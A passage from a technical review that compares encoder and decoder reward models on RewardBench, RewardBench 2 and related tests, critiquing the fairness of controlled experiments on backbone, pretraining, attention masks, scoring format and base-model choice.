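OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) is the encoder that appears most often in these comparisons. It has 435 million parameters and is trained on four public datasets. The model's card, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, gives its accuracy on held-out pairs from each: 61.6% on answers to questions researched on the web, 71.5% on summaries, 69.3% on Anthropic's dialogues and 99.9% on a synthetic set. The developers suspect that some surface pattern in the synthetic set reveals the answer.

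On RewardBench the model scored 54.3, only slightly better than guessing. The table compares it with other models that Lambert and colleagues tested in 2024. PairRM is the public version of the PairRanker design, and Better-PairRM is a successor. Both score responses jointly.

| Model | Backbone | Parameters | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | Decoder | 8B | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
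| OpenAssistant Pythia | Decoder | 1.4B | 69.5 | 88.5 | 48.7 | 65.3 | 77.5 |
| Better-PairRM | Encoder | 0.4B | 67.6 | 95.5 | 39.3 | 83.2 | 49.8 |
| PairRM | Encoder | 0.4B | 59.2 | 90.2 | 52.2 | 40.1 | 49.0 |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | Encoder | 0.4B | 54.3 | 83.2 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 34.0 |
| SteamSHP-XL | T5 | 3B | 49.4 | 85.5 | 36.8 | 29.0 | 38.4 |
| OpenLLaMA, Anthropic data | Decoder | 3B | 48.8 | 81.8 | 37.3 | 35.1 | 32.8 |
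| Beaver reward model | Decoder | 7B | 45.4 | 81.8 | 28.7 | 29.4 | 34.6 |

The encoder's 34.0 on Reasoning is more likely due to its training data than to its architecture. The two decoders at the bottom of the table, one of them 16 times larger than the encoder, have almost the same Reasoning score and a lower total. Neither OpenAssistant's four datasets nor Anthropic's dialogues concentrate on code or mathematics. OpenAssistant's own 1.4-billion-parameter decoder did much better, with 77.5 on Reasoning, but the project's 6.9-billion-parameter decoder, from an earlier version of the series, reached only 58.6. The changes between those two versions affected the score more than the fivefold difference in size.

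Pan gives the OpenAssistant encoder an overall score of 64.9, with 38.5 on Reasoning. The overall score is an unweighted average of three categories, because Pan merged Chat and Chat Hard into one. Pan describes the merged score, 82.8, as a weighted average, but weighting the official Chat and Chat Hard scores, 83.2 and 22.8, by the number of pairs gives 49. Using 49 lowers the overall score to about 54, close to the official one. If Pan calculated the other models' Chat scores in the same way, those scores may also give the hard pairs too little weight.

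Some of the disagreement may come from the software. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, the benchmark's lead author ran five copies of one text through a DeBERTa model in a single batch. The scores should have been identical but ranged from −1.98 to −2.74. Another model's accuracy on a different test set rose from 43.1% to 47.7% when the batch size changed from 1 to 5. The author expects an error of 1% to 3% on most results, so small gaps on a leaderboard are weak evidence that one model is better, even when the test set is large.

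On RewardBench 2, the OpenAssistant encoder scores 32.0.

### Recent decoders

The closest decoder in size is the smallest model in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series, which has 600 million parameters and uses Qwen3 as its backbone. Its developers report 85.2 on RewardBench and 61.3 on RewardBench 2, about 31 and 29 points higher than the OpenAssistant encoder. These scores look reliable because Malik and colleagues also report scores for three larger models in the series, and theirs differ from the developers' by at most 0.2 points.

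Another Skywork-Reward-V2 model, built on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, leads those results at 84.1. A 72-billion-parameter generative judge follows at 82.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scores 79.5. None of the 21 models in the table of leaders is an encoder. On the older RewardBench, several decoders had reached 94 or 95 by the time Skywork-Reward-V2 came out, which leaves little room to tell good models apart.

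### TinyRM

The strongest evidence for encoders comes from Pan's TinyRM. Pan trained separate ModernBERT models for chat, reasoning and safety, and a general model on all the data.

| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyRM, large specialists | 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| TinyRM, base specialists | 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
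| TinyRM, large general model | 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not public | 93.0 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 86.4 |

These scores are all Pan's averages over three categories. The reasoning specialist slightly outscores a decoder 175 times its size, which shows at least that an encoder can handle RewardBench's code and mathematics pairs.

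All the TinyRM scores come from the fill-in-the-blank prompt, the best of Pan's three formats. Pan also froze some of the lower layers, which keeps their pretrained weights unchanged. Pan trained the reasoning specialist models with DoRA, a method that splits each weight matrix into a magnitude and a direction and trains a compact update to the direction. According to Pan, DoRA improved reasoning considerably over ordinary fine-tuning.

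The specialist chat models were trained on about 183,000 pairs, most of them from Anthropic's dialogues. The reasoning models were trained on 54,600 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset, and the safety models on about 42,000 from Skywork and PKU-SafeRLHF. The general model was trained on all of these pairs, about 279,000 in total. One epoch of extra training on conversations raised the large chat model's score from 78.8 to 83.9, but the headline score of 86.4 does not include this gain.

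The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model is uneven, partly because TinyRM uses joint scoring while ordinary reward models on RewardBench score each response separately, as Pan acknowledges. Zhao and colleagues found that joint scoring added about two points, but nobody has measured its advantage for TinyRM. The comparison with Claude is fair in this respect, because Claude also compared the two responses directly. So is a comparison with RLHFlow's pair-preference model, an 8-billion-parameter decoder that takes both responses at once. Lambert and colleagues measured it at 94.7 on Reasoning and 89.7 on Safety, against 91.2 and 89.3 for the large TinyRM specialists.

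Using specialists probably matters more. RewardBench labels each pair by section, which identifies the specialist to use, but a user with a mixed stream of prompts would have to sort them first. Each specialist also has to learn only one kind of judgement. A safety specialist can favour refusals without lowering the chat score. When one large model handled all three domains, the average dropped by almost 11 points to 75.6, below the average of the much smaller base specialists. Even the general model had some help, because its input began with an instruction chosen for the domain. Pan tried to combine the specialists by averaging their weights, but the resulting model did not perform well in every domain.

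Pan ran an automated search over the learning rate, the number of frozen layers, the size of the DoRA update and the wording of the instruction. The paper doesn't mention a validation set for this search. If Pan picked the settings by their RewardBench scores, the reported results are the best of many attempts on the test and will be somewhat too high.

This effect is probably modest. If 20 settings all had a true accuracy of 90% on the 740 Safety pairs, and their measured accuracies varied independently, the best measured accuracy would on average be about 2 points too high. Results on the same pairs tend to rise and fall together, which makes the effect smaller. Still, chance may have decided some of the chosen settings, since the best large chat model had 26 of its 28 layers frozen and the best base chat model had only 2 of 22.

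So 75.6 is a better starting point than 86.4 for comparison with an ordinary reward model. It is well above the OpenAssistant encoder's score and about 10 points below that of the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, although the two averages weight the sections differently. Pan reports no results on RewardBench 2.

### A small DeBERTa in and out of distribution

A 2026 model card shows how much a score can depend on the choice of test. An individual developer built EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, which has 184 million parameters, for a platform that evaluates language models. The developer used the Bradley–Terry loss with separate scoring and trained the model for one epoch on 60,700 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset with preference labels from a language model.

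The model scored 70.3% on 1,987 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The developer ran the OpenAssistant encoder on the same pairs and got 60.1%. The 10-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, and the model is less than half the size of the OpenAssistant encoder. On RewardBench 2, however, the OpenAssistant encoder scores higher.

| Domain | EvalForge, 184M | OpenAssistant, 435M | Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B |
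|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 28.8 | 38.5 | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 23.1 | 26.9 | 66.3 |
| Math | 47.1 | 50.3 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 35.8 | 36.7 | 96.7 |
| Focus | 15.8 | 27.7 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 1.4 | 12.0 | 81.2 |
| Average | 25.3 | 32.0 | 84.1 |

The UltraFeedback test favoured the EvalForge model, because the model's training pairs and the test pairs had the same source of prompts and the same kind of automatic annotator. Any preference of that annotator the model learned in training, such as one for long and elaborate answers, would also help it on the test. The OpenAssistant model was trained on other datasets, mostly with human labels, and had to transfer what it learned. The 10-point lead mainly shows that the smaller model learned UltraFeedback's labels. A complete comparison would also test the EvalForge model on OpenAssistant's four datasets, where the OpenAssistant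 model would have the advantage. The developer makes much the same point and explicitly declines to call the EvalForge model better.

On 985 pairs from a cleaned version of the UltraFeedback test data, Interconnects measured the accuracy of OpenAssistant's 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, a decoder, at 59% to 60%, depending on the batch size. The OpenAssistant encoder scored about the same on the UltraFeedback pairs it was tested on, although the decoder beats it by 15 points on RewardBench. At least for these two models, which weren't trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy on that dataset is a weak indicator of quality elsewhere.

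The RewardBench 2 result is slightly better than the random floor the developer describes, because the average includes Ties, where guessing scores far below 25%. Over the other five domains, the model averages 30.1% and the OpenAssistant model 36.0%. The model's scores also vary widely by domain. Math is well above chance, but Focus, at 15.8% on 495 prompts, is too far below chance to be bad luck, so the model must often prefer a response to the wrong question. The OpenAssistant encoder had the same problem with similar material in RewardBench's Chat Hard section.

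Neither benchmark measures whether the model agrees with the people who would use it. The developer collected 15 blind votes from one person, and the model matched 6 of them. With so few votes, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%, so the result is very weak evidence.

The card also reports a failed run with a learning rate of 0.00005, whose accuracy on the same UltraFeedback test was 51%, indistinguishable from guessing. The successful model used 0.00002. The two runs don't show whether the higher rate always fails or this run was unlucky, but someone who had tried only that rate could have concluded that this encoder can't learn preferences. A comparison of backbones therefore has to tune the learning rate for each one, since a rate that suits a decoder may keep an encoder from learning.

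### What differs besides the backbone

The table collects the main differences between the models. The RewardBench figures for TinyRM are Pan's averages over three categories.

| Model | Backbone | Year | Parameters | Training pairs | Scoring | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Encoder | 2023 | 435M | Four public datasets | Separate | 54.3 | 32.0 |
| TinyRM specialists | Encoder | 2025 | 400M each | 42,000 to 183,000 each | Joint | 86.4 | – |
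| TinyRM general model | Encoder | 2025 | 400M | 279,000 | Joint | 75.6 | – |
| EvalForge | Encoder | 2026 | 184M | 60,700 | Separate | – | 25.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest | Decoder | 2025 | 600M | 26 million | Separate | 85.2 | 61.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Decoder | 2025 | 8B | 26 million | Separate | 93.7 | 78.2 |

Among the Qwen3 models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scores on RewardBench 2 rise with size, from 61.3 at 600 million parameters to 68.3 at 1.7 billion, 75.5 at 4 billion and 78.2 at 8 billion. Comparing a 400-million-parameter encoder with an 8-billion-parameter decoder therefore mixes the effect of the backbone with an effect of size that could easily be 17 points or more. But size can't explain much of the gap between the OpenAssistant encoder and the smallest Skywork model, which has only 1.4 times as many parameters.

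The training data differ far more. The smallest Skywork model was trained on about 90 times as many pairs as TinyRM's general model and over 400 times as many as EvalForge's. The pairs were probably better, too. Skywork's developers had people verify a small set of labels using search engines and other tools, used those labels to guide language models in labelling more pairs, and then automatically filtered tens of millions of public pairs. Averaged over seven benchmarks, their smallest model scores 70.9, while their previous-generation model with 27 billion parameters scores 71.2. On RewardBench 2 alone, the smaller model is 14 points behind, so how the two compare also depends on the choice of benchmark.

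Between the release of DeBERTaV3 in 2021 and Qwen3 in 2025, pretraining data and preference datasets improved, and developers gained public benchmarks to aim at. No one seems to have trained an encoder on a dataset close in size to Skywork's 26 million pairs. EvalForge's developer correctly notes that encoders as a group rank near the bottom of RewardBench 2, where the strong entries score between 61 and 84. However, most of those encoders are old or lightly trained.

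### Overlap between training data and benchmarks

A benchmark score can also be too high because of contamination, which means the model was trained on test material. Lambert and colleagues warned of this for RewardBench, whose chat pairs come from two public evaluations, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Preference datasets often contain data from one another, so a developer may train on these evaluations without knowing it. Pan used a decontaminated version of the Skywork data to reduce this risk.

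Developers can also fit a benchmark without copying any of it, by keeping the data and settings that raise its score. Malik and colleagues found signs of this: scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.97 among 17 reward models they trained themselves, but a weaker one among models from other developers. They interpret the difference as possible "metric capture" by the first benchmark. Skywork's developers found that models that improved from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not consistently improve on other tests. They also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench either used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. These high scores from decoders are therefore much weaker evidence about decoders than 20 independent results would be.

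RewardBench 2 is less exposed to contamination because most of its prompts were previously unreleased. Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations of language models. Now that the benchmark is public, however, later reward models could be trained on it. A pool of tens of millions of pairs from more than 40 public sources, like Skywork's, is especially hard to keep free of benchmark prompts.

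Contamination would favour the recent decoders over the OpenAssistant encoder, which is older than both benchmarks. It is unlikely to explain most of the 29-point gap on RewardBench 2, because that benchmark uses new prompts and the smallest Skywork model also does well on several other benchmarks. But it could greatly affect differences of two or three points near the top of either leaderboard.

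## Controlled experiments on backbone architecture

A fair comparison of encoders and decoders as reward models would change the backbone but keep the pretraining data, number of parameters, preference pairs, and scoring format (separate or joint) the same. The developer would also put equal effort into tuning each model, because a single setting can decide the outcome, as the learning rate did for EvalForge's encoder.

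A search found no study that meets all five conditions. Several experiments meet some of the conditions, but most of those experiments measure something other than preferences. TinyRM, the highest-scoring encoder on RewardBench, has no matching decoder.

### Encoders and decoders with the same pretraining

The Ettin models meet the first two conditions. Weller and colleagues trained both an encoder and a decoder at each size, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 2 trillion tokens with the same learning rate and schedule.

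One of their tests was MNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2, one point above the 400-million-parameter decoder's 88.2. The 400-million-parameter encoder scored 91.3, which is 3.1 points above the decoder of the same size. MNLI's usual test splits have about 9,800 questions each, so the 3.1-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, while the 1-point gap is only just outside the range of sampling error. Encoders also did better at finding relevant passages for search queries, while decoders led on average on tasks that required generating text.

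A reward model, like an MNLI classifier, makes one judgement about a finished text, so the result gives some reason to expect an encoder to do well. But the sentences in MNLI are short and contain nearly everything needed to answer. Judging a response often takes outside knowledge, and the Ettin decoders did much better on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. That comparison is not very fair to the encoders, which had to answer by filling in mask tokens added to the end of the text. Even so, the 400-million-parameter encoder beat the decoder by 35.6 to 33.6 on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. None of the tests involved preferences, and all of the models were far smaller than a typical strong reward model, which has 8 billion parameters.

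The missing experiment would now be fairly easy to run, since the Ettin models and their training data are public. Someone could put the same score head on the encoder and decoder of each size, train them on the same preference pairs, and tune the learning rate for each model. The results would also show whether any gap in accuracy grows or shrinks with model size.

### Switching objectives after pretraining

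Developers who want an encoder often convert a decoder instead of pretraining from scratch. Weller and colleagues tested this by training their finished decoders on another 50 billion tokens to predict masked words with full attention.

On MNLI, the converted decoders scored about the same as the original ones despite the extra training. The 400-million-parameter encoder still beat a converted decoder with 1 billion parameters, though that decoder got only about a third as much extra training. Conversion helped more with search, where the 400-million-parameter converted decoder scored 41.4 and the encoder 42.2. Encoders converted into decoders did worse than the original decoders on generation, by more than 6 points at the largest size.

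Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in a concurrent study. In nearly all their tests, training first on next-token prediction and then on masked words gave better encoders than training on masked words alone. Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the amount of data, because the other study pretrained its models on only 100 billion tokens. Next-token prediction gives a training signal at every token rather than only at the masked ones, so a decoder should learn faster when text is scarce. Consistent with this, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found next-token prediction more data-efficient when they compared the objectives at different training lengths. But their runs stopped far short of the 2 trillion tokens used to train the Ettin models, so they don't show whether the advantage disappears at that scale.

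### Removing a decoder's causal mask

*Small Heads, Strong Decisions* describes a much quicker conversion. The researchers removed the causal mask from Qwen3-0.6B, a decoder with 600 million parameters, at the start of fine-tuning. The model answered questions about a text by choosing from a list of options. A small head compared the vector for the question with the vector for each option, and the researchers tried both last-token and mean pooling for each. They trained the model on 15 datasets and tested it on those and five others.

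| Pooling of question / options | In-domain, causal | In-domain, full attention | Held-out, causal | Held-out, full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token / last token | 82.0 | 77.1 | 78.0 | 66.2 |
| Mean / last token | 81.7 | 77.2 | 76.7 | 71.3 |
| Mean / mean | 81.8 | 78.3 | 76.8 | 70.7 |
| Last token / mean | 81.8 | 75.8 | 76.2 | 64.4 |

Full attention lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.0 points on the datasets used in training and by 5.4 to 11.8 points on the others. The losses were largest in reading comprehension and rule-based tasks. On Belebele, a reading test, accuracy fell by 14 to 25 points. Accuracy in sorting news articles by topic hardly fell when the model used mean pooling for the question.

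The experiment tested Qwen3 with its causal mask removed and did not include a model pretrained as an encoder, so the result does not show that encoders are worse. Qwen3 was pretrained with the mask. Without it, each token takes in information from later positions, which never happened in pretraining, and every layer receives vectors unlike those it learned to process. Fine-tuning then has to adapt the model to this change as well as teach it the task. Its ability to do so was limited, because the original weights were frozen and only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to each layer, were trained.

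MNLI, which was also one of the 15 training datasets here, shows the difference clearly. Removing the mask lowered Qwen3's score on it by 1 to 4 points, although Ettin's real encoders beat its decoders on the same task. If full attention itself caused the loss, the Ettin encoders should also have scored lower than the decoders.

An extra training stage after removing the causal mask might improve the results. *DMRetriever* (2025), which introduced a family of search models for disaster management, also removed the mask from Qwen3-0.6B, but then trained the model to fill in missing words before training it to search. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* had no such stage, and the researchers say they did not test longer training or larger adapters. They also trained each version only once, although differences of this size are unlikely to come from the random seed.

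None of the tasks used preference pairs either. The closest were HelpSteer2 and OASST1, in which the model rates chatbot messages on fixed scales. Neither is among the datasets the researchers single out for substantial losses, so judgements of responses may have suffered less than the averages suggest.

### Adding a causal mask to a bidirectional model

*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (Zhan, Liu and Gao, 2026) reports what is in effect the reverse experiment. It used Dream-7B, a diffusion language model with full attention. Such a model starts with a fully masked response and fills in the tokens over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. Zhan and colleagues added a score head and trained it to predict, from a partly masked solution to a school mathematics problem, whether the final answer would be correct. They compared a version that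 kept full attention with one that had a causal mask.

The measure of quality was ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The full-attention scorer's ROC-AUC rose from 0.54 on almost fully masked text to 0.77 on nearly finished text, and it beat the causal scorer at every stage in between.

On finished solutions, full attention reached 0.78 and the causal version 0.61. Most of that gap came from the pooling. The causal scorer had averaged the vectors of all tokens, and when Zhan and colleagues switched it to the last token, it rose to 0.73. With full attention, the choice of pooling hardly mattered. Two scorers trained only on finished solutions classified 91.8% of them correctly with either kind. This agrees with what Suganthan and colleagues found for Gemma 2 on GLUE. A comparison of masks can therefore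 greatly exaggerate the benefit of full attention if both models use the mean.

Some of the gap remained after the change of pooling. A causal scorer trained only on finished solutions was 7.8 points less accurate than the one with full attention. But Dream's developers had built it by further training Qwen2.5-7B, a causal decoder, with full attention. The causal scorer therefore had to readjust to the causal mask, and it seemed to be catching up, as its deficit on nearly finished text shrank from 13.6 points to 9.5 with about twice as many training steps.

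Qwen3 did better with a causal mask and Dream did better without one. In both cases, the better mask was the one used in the model's most recent training before the experiment. The simplest explanation is that changing the mask in either direction hurts performance. When Zhan and colleagues blanked out the right half of each text, the ROC-AUC of the scorer with full attention changed by only about 0.001, which is also evidence against the idea that full attention does better because it lets tokens use the text that follows them.

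The results might be different again for preference accuracy. The labels recorded whether an answer was correct, and ROC-AUC compares solutions to different problems as well as solutions to the same problem, so a scorer can do well by recognising easy problems. This seems to have happened to some extent. The scorer with full attention had a ROC-AUC of 0.78 but did no better than chance at picking the best of eight solutions to the same problem.

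### Teaching a decoder an encoder's attention

Other work keeps the decoder and tries to compensate for its causal mask during training. Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, argues that causal attention makes decoder reward models concentrate on the end of the text, and that scoring the two responses separately prevents the models from comparing them word by word.

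The evidence for the first weakness comes from a reward model trained on Anthropic's dialogues. Zang divided each dialogue into ten parts and found that, when the model made a mistake, its attention often jumped towards the last parts. When Zang masked the text progressively from the beginning, accuracy dropped only after about 80% of the text was masked.

The masking result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two texts of a pair in this dataset are identical up to the final reply. Masking from the front therefore removes nothing that distinguishes them until it reaches the replies. An encoder might well show the same pattern, but Zang did not test one. The paper also describes the causal attention mask backwards in places, as if it hid earlier text from each token instead of later text. The evidence for the second weakness is a single example in which a successful model and an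 unsuccessful one show different attention patterns.

The proposed remedy, interaction distillation, uses an encoder as a teacher. The teacher is a DeBERTa model fine-tuned on SNLI, a dataset much like MNLI. It reads the chosen and rejected texts together as one input, so its attention weights link every token to every other, both within each text and between the two. The reward model, built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, computes a similar set of weights in its last layer as if it had no mask and could see both texts. Training then minimises

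$$L = L_{\text{BT}} + \eta\, L_{\text{att}},$$

where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss, $L_{\text{att}}$ measures how far the reward model's simulated weights are from the teacher's, and $\eta$ sets the balance. The simulated weights serve only to compute the loss. The finished reward model still has its causal mask and scores each response separately, so it costs no more to run.

Zang tested the method on RewardBench and on RMB, another reward model benchmark, with one part for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The average over the six parts rose from 64.8% to 68.1%. Reasoning improved most, from 61.4% to 67.2%. The best of several rival methods, which deal with noise in the labels, averaged 66.9%. (The text of the paper gives 68.25% for the new method where its table has 68.08%. A one-point misprint in the table's helpfulness score would explain this, and it would also make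 the paper's other comparisons add up.)

The comparison of teachers is more informative about architecture. When Zang used a DeBERTa teacher that hadn't been fine-tuned on SNLI, accuracy on RMB was 56.5%, about the same as the ordinary reward model's 56.7%. An untuned BERT teacher gave 56.9%. Both teachers have full attention, so full attention by itself contributed almost nothing to accuracy on RMB, and the gain depended on fine-tuning the teacher on SNLI's human labels. A decoder fine-tuned on SNLI might have been just as good a teacher, but Zang didn't try one. The untuned DeBERTa teacher did help somewhat in another test, where policies trained with the resulting reward model won 54% of decided comparisons on helpfulness and 61% on harmlessness against policies trained with the ordinary one.

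Removing the part of the loss for attention within each text reduced accuracy by about 1.5 points, and removing the part that links the two texts reduced it by about 0.6. These differences are small and come from one benchmark, but they suggest that the missing comparison between responses is the smaller of the two problems.

### Masked-slot reward models

Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used encoders as reward models in *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries*. The input is the prompt, the response, a question about whether the response is correct, and a mask token. The encoder predicts the masked word, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. This is similar to Pan's fill-in-the-blank prompt, except that each response gets its own score.

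In the full system, a decoder from the OPT family first writes two explanations for each response, one as if the response were correct and one as if it were incorrect. The encoder reads the response with each explanation, and the higher of the two probabilities becomes the score. Ning and colleagues compared this system with decoders on the two parts of RMB and on SHP, a dataset of preferences derived from Reddit votes. The table shows the average accuracy across the three.

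| Backbone | Type of reward model | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Masked slot | 50.6 | 60.4 |
| DeBERTa-large | Masked slot | 54.5 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Generative | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Generative | 56.2 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Bradley–Terry | 57.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bradley–Terry | 58.7 | – |

The encoders score lowest without explanations and highest with them. Ning and colleagues conclude that masked language models make better use of explanations and are therefore a more promising basis for reward models. But the highest-scoring system combines an encoder with a decoder, which may supply knowledge that BERT lacks. The encoders also received a pair of explanations, one for each possible verdict, while the generative models did not get this pair and instead explained a response before judging it. A fair comparison would give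 every backbone the same explanations. The results without explanations are closer to a test of the backbone alone, and there the decoders score about 2 to 8 points higher, with roughly twenty times as many parameters.

All these accuracies are low. Every system scored between 50% and 54% on SHP, so the SHP scores, which make up a third of the average, give almost no evidence about which system is better.

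The paper's case for encoders also rests on e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with written explanations. Without the explanations, Llama 3 scored 63% and DeBERTa 60%. With them, DeBERTa reached 92% and Llama 3 only 72%. The scores without explanations are suspiciously low. In *Small Heads, Strong Decisions*, Qwen3-0.6B, which has less than a tenth of Llama 3's parameters, reached 87% on SNLI after fine-tuning on 20,000 of its examples. The models in this comparison could probably have done much better, and explanations written for such a dataset often reveal the answer.

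Ning and colleagues also argue that understanding a text and judging a response are basically the same skill, because a model's confidence in one closely tracked its confidence in the other. They measured this on e-SNLI after defining "the second sentence follows from the first" as the preferred answer. This definition makes the two tasks nearly identical, so a close match was to be expected and does not generalize to real preferences.

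### Encoders as safety judges

Safety judges decide whether a chatbot's response is harmful. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ModernBERT and Ettin encoders as safety judges and compared them with large language models and specialised decoders such as LlamaGuard. They argue that a judge needs to understand text but not write it, which should suit an encoder.

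To get training data, they sent nearly 10,000 prompts to 16 chatbots, many of them with several kinds of attack designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and collected about 563,000 responses. Seven existing decoder-based judges then voted on whether each response was harmful, and the encoders learned to predict the majority vote. The encoders' training labels therefore came from the same kind of model they are compared with. The decoders did not learn from these labels, which breaks the condition that both sides should have the same training data.

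The judges also disagreed a great deal. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.23, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Jeon and colleagues made a second training set from only the responses that all the judges considered safe or at least five considered harmful, which removed 45% of the data and raised kappa to 0.81. Training on each set separately can show whether noisy labels or the encoder itself limits accuracy.

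The labels in the final test are a more serious problem. The test consists of about 42,900 responses to 1,400 prompts from two public benchmarks, and each response inherits the label of its prompt. If a chatbot politely refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the refusal is labeled harmful because the request was. A judge that correctly calls the refusal harmless is marked wrong, so the test favors judges that look only at the prompt. A higher score for encoders or decoders would therefore be weak evidence that they judge responses better. The test is also effectively smaller than 42,900 independent examples, because each prompt appears about 30 times.

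Jeon and colleagues kept all responses to a prompt on the same side of the split between training and validation data. This precaution is worth copying in preference work, because a model could otherwise match a validation prompt to one from training and output its usual label regardless of the response.

### The effect of joint scoring

Scoring format is easier to isolate, because the same backbone can be trained with either format. *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares the formats on Alpaca-7B, a decoder from 2023 that is now mainly of historical interest. Both versions were trained on about 76,000 of Anthropic's dialogues with the same learning rates. The joint version reads the prompt and both responses and outputs one number, positive if the first response is better.

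| Version | Passes over the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | 1 | 67.5% |
| Separate scoring | 3 | 69.8% |
| Joint scoring | 1 | 70.8% |
| Joint scoring with two extra losses | 1 | 71.5% |

The two extra losses are meant to reduce the order effect. One penalises any difference between $f(a,b)$ and $-f(b,a)$, where $f(a,b)$ is the output when response $a$ comes first. The other pushes $f(a,a)$ towards zero. These losses encourage consistency but do not guarantee it.

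In the main result, the joint version leads by 4 points, 71.5% to 67.5%. But its extra losses require the model to process each pair in the reverse order and one of its responses twice, so it used roughly three times as much computation per pair. Without those losses, the lead is 3.3 points.

The separate version also seems to have been undertrained, since it gained 2.3 points from two more passes. Wang and colleagues call the comparison with this longer run unfair to the joint model, which had only one pass. But the longer run is the better match in computation for the version with extra losses, which leads it by 1.7 points. The test set has about 5,100 pairs, so a gap of up to about 1.8 points could be sampling error if the two results were independent. The 0.7 points attributed to the extra losses are well within that range.

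This suggests that joint scoring gives this decoder an advantage of 1 to 4 points, consistent with the 2 points that Zhao and colleagues found for T5. An encoder might gain more because it lets each response attend to the other, while in a decoder only the second response can attend to the first.

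## Controlled experiments on base model, data and training settings

The attention mask is only one of the choices that affect a reward model's accuracy. Several experiments use only decoders and vary the base model (the pretrained model used as the backbone), the preference data or the training settings. Their results also help in interpreting comparisons between encoders and decoders. If two decoders of similar size can differ by more than 20 points after training on the same data, a smaller gap between one encoder and one decoder is weak evidence about architecture.

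### Forty base models on one small dataset

In December 2024, more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench used a Llama 3 model as their base. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, tested whether this was a good default. They fine-tuned 40 decoder chat models, with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters each, on the same prompts and responses and measured their accuracy on RewardBench.

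The data came from HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 prompts with two responses each. Human annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added direct comparisons of the two responses, and 6,766 training pairs remained after filtering. Ahrabian and colleagues trained each base model in two ways, using either the Bradley–Terry loss on the pairs or rating regression, which trains the model to predict the ratings. They tried ten learning rates for every combination of model and method.

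The table compares the Llama model in each size group with the best model in that group.

| Method | Size group | Llama default | Best base model | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Under 3B | Llama 3.2 1B, 55.6 | Gemma 2 2B, 69.9 | 14.3 | 26% |
| Bradley–Terry | 3B to 6B | Llama 3.2 3B, 56.9 | Qwen2.5 3B, 70.5 | 13.6 | 24% |
| Bradley–Terry | 6B and over | Llama 3.1 8B, 68.7 | Qwen2.5 7B, 76.1 | 7.4 | 11% |
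| Rating regression | Under 3B | Llama 3.2 1B, 67.8 | Qwen2.5 1.5B, 78.6 | 10.8 | 16% |
| Rating regression | 3B to 6B | Llama 3.2 3B, 77.7 | Qwen2.5 3B, 80.8 | 3.1 | 4% |
| Rating regression | 6B and over | Llama 3.1 8B, 83.2 | Gemma 2 9B, 88.1 | 4.9 | 6% |

Ahrabian and colleagues describe these as gains of 3% to 14%, but the figures are percentage points. Part of the largest gain comes from model size, because Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters and the Llama model it beats has 1.2 billion. Qwen2.5 1.5B is closer in size to that Llama model and beats it by about 11 points with either method.

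The Bradley–Terry results are less reliable than the regression results. Falcon3 10B, the largest model in the study, scored 85.9 with regression and 57.7 with Bradley–Terry, and one version of Mistral 7B scored 78.9 and 54.5. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley–Terry. They also chose each model's checkpoint by its accuracy on only 352 validation pairs. The standard error is 2.4 points at 70% accuracy, so the ranking of base models partly reflects which runs happened to go well.

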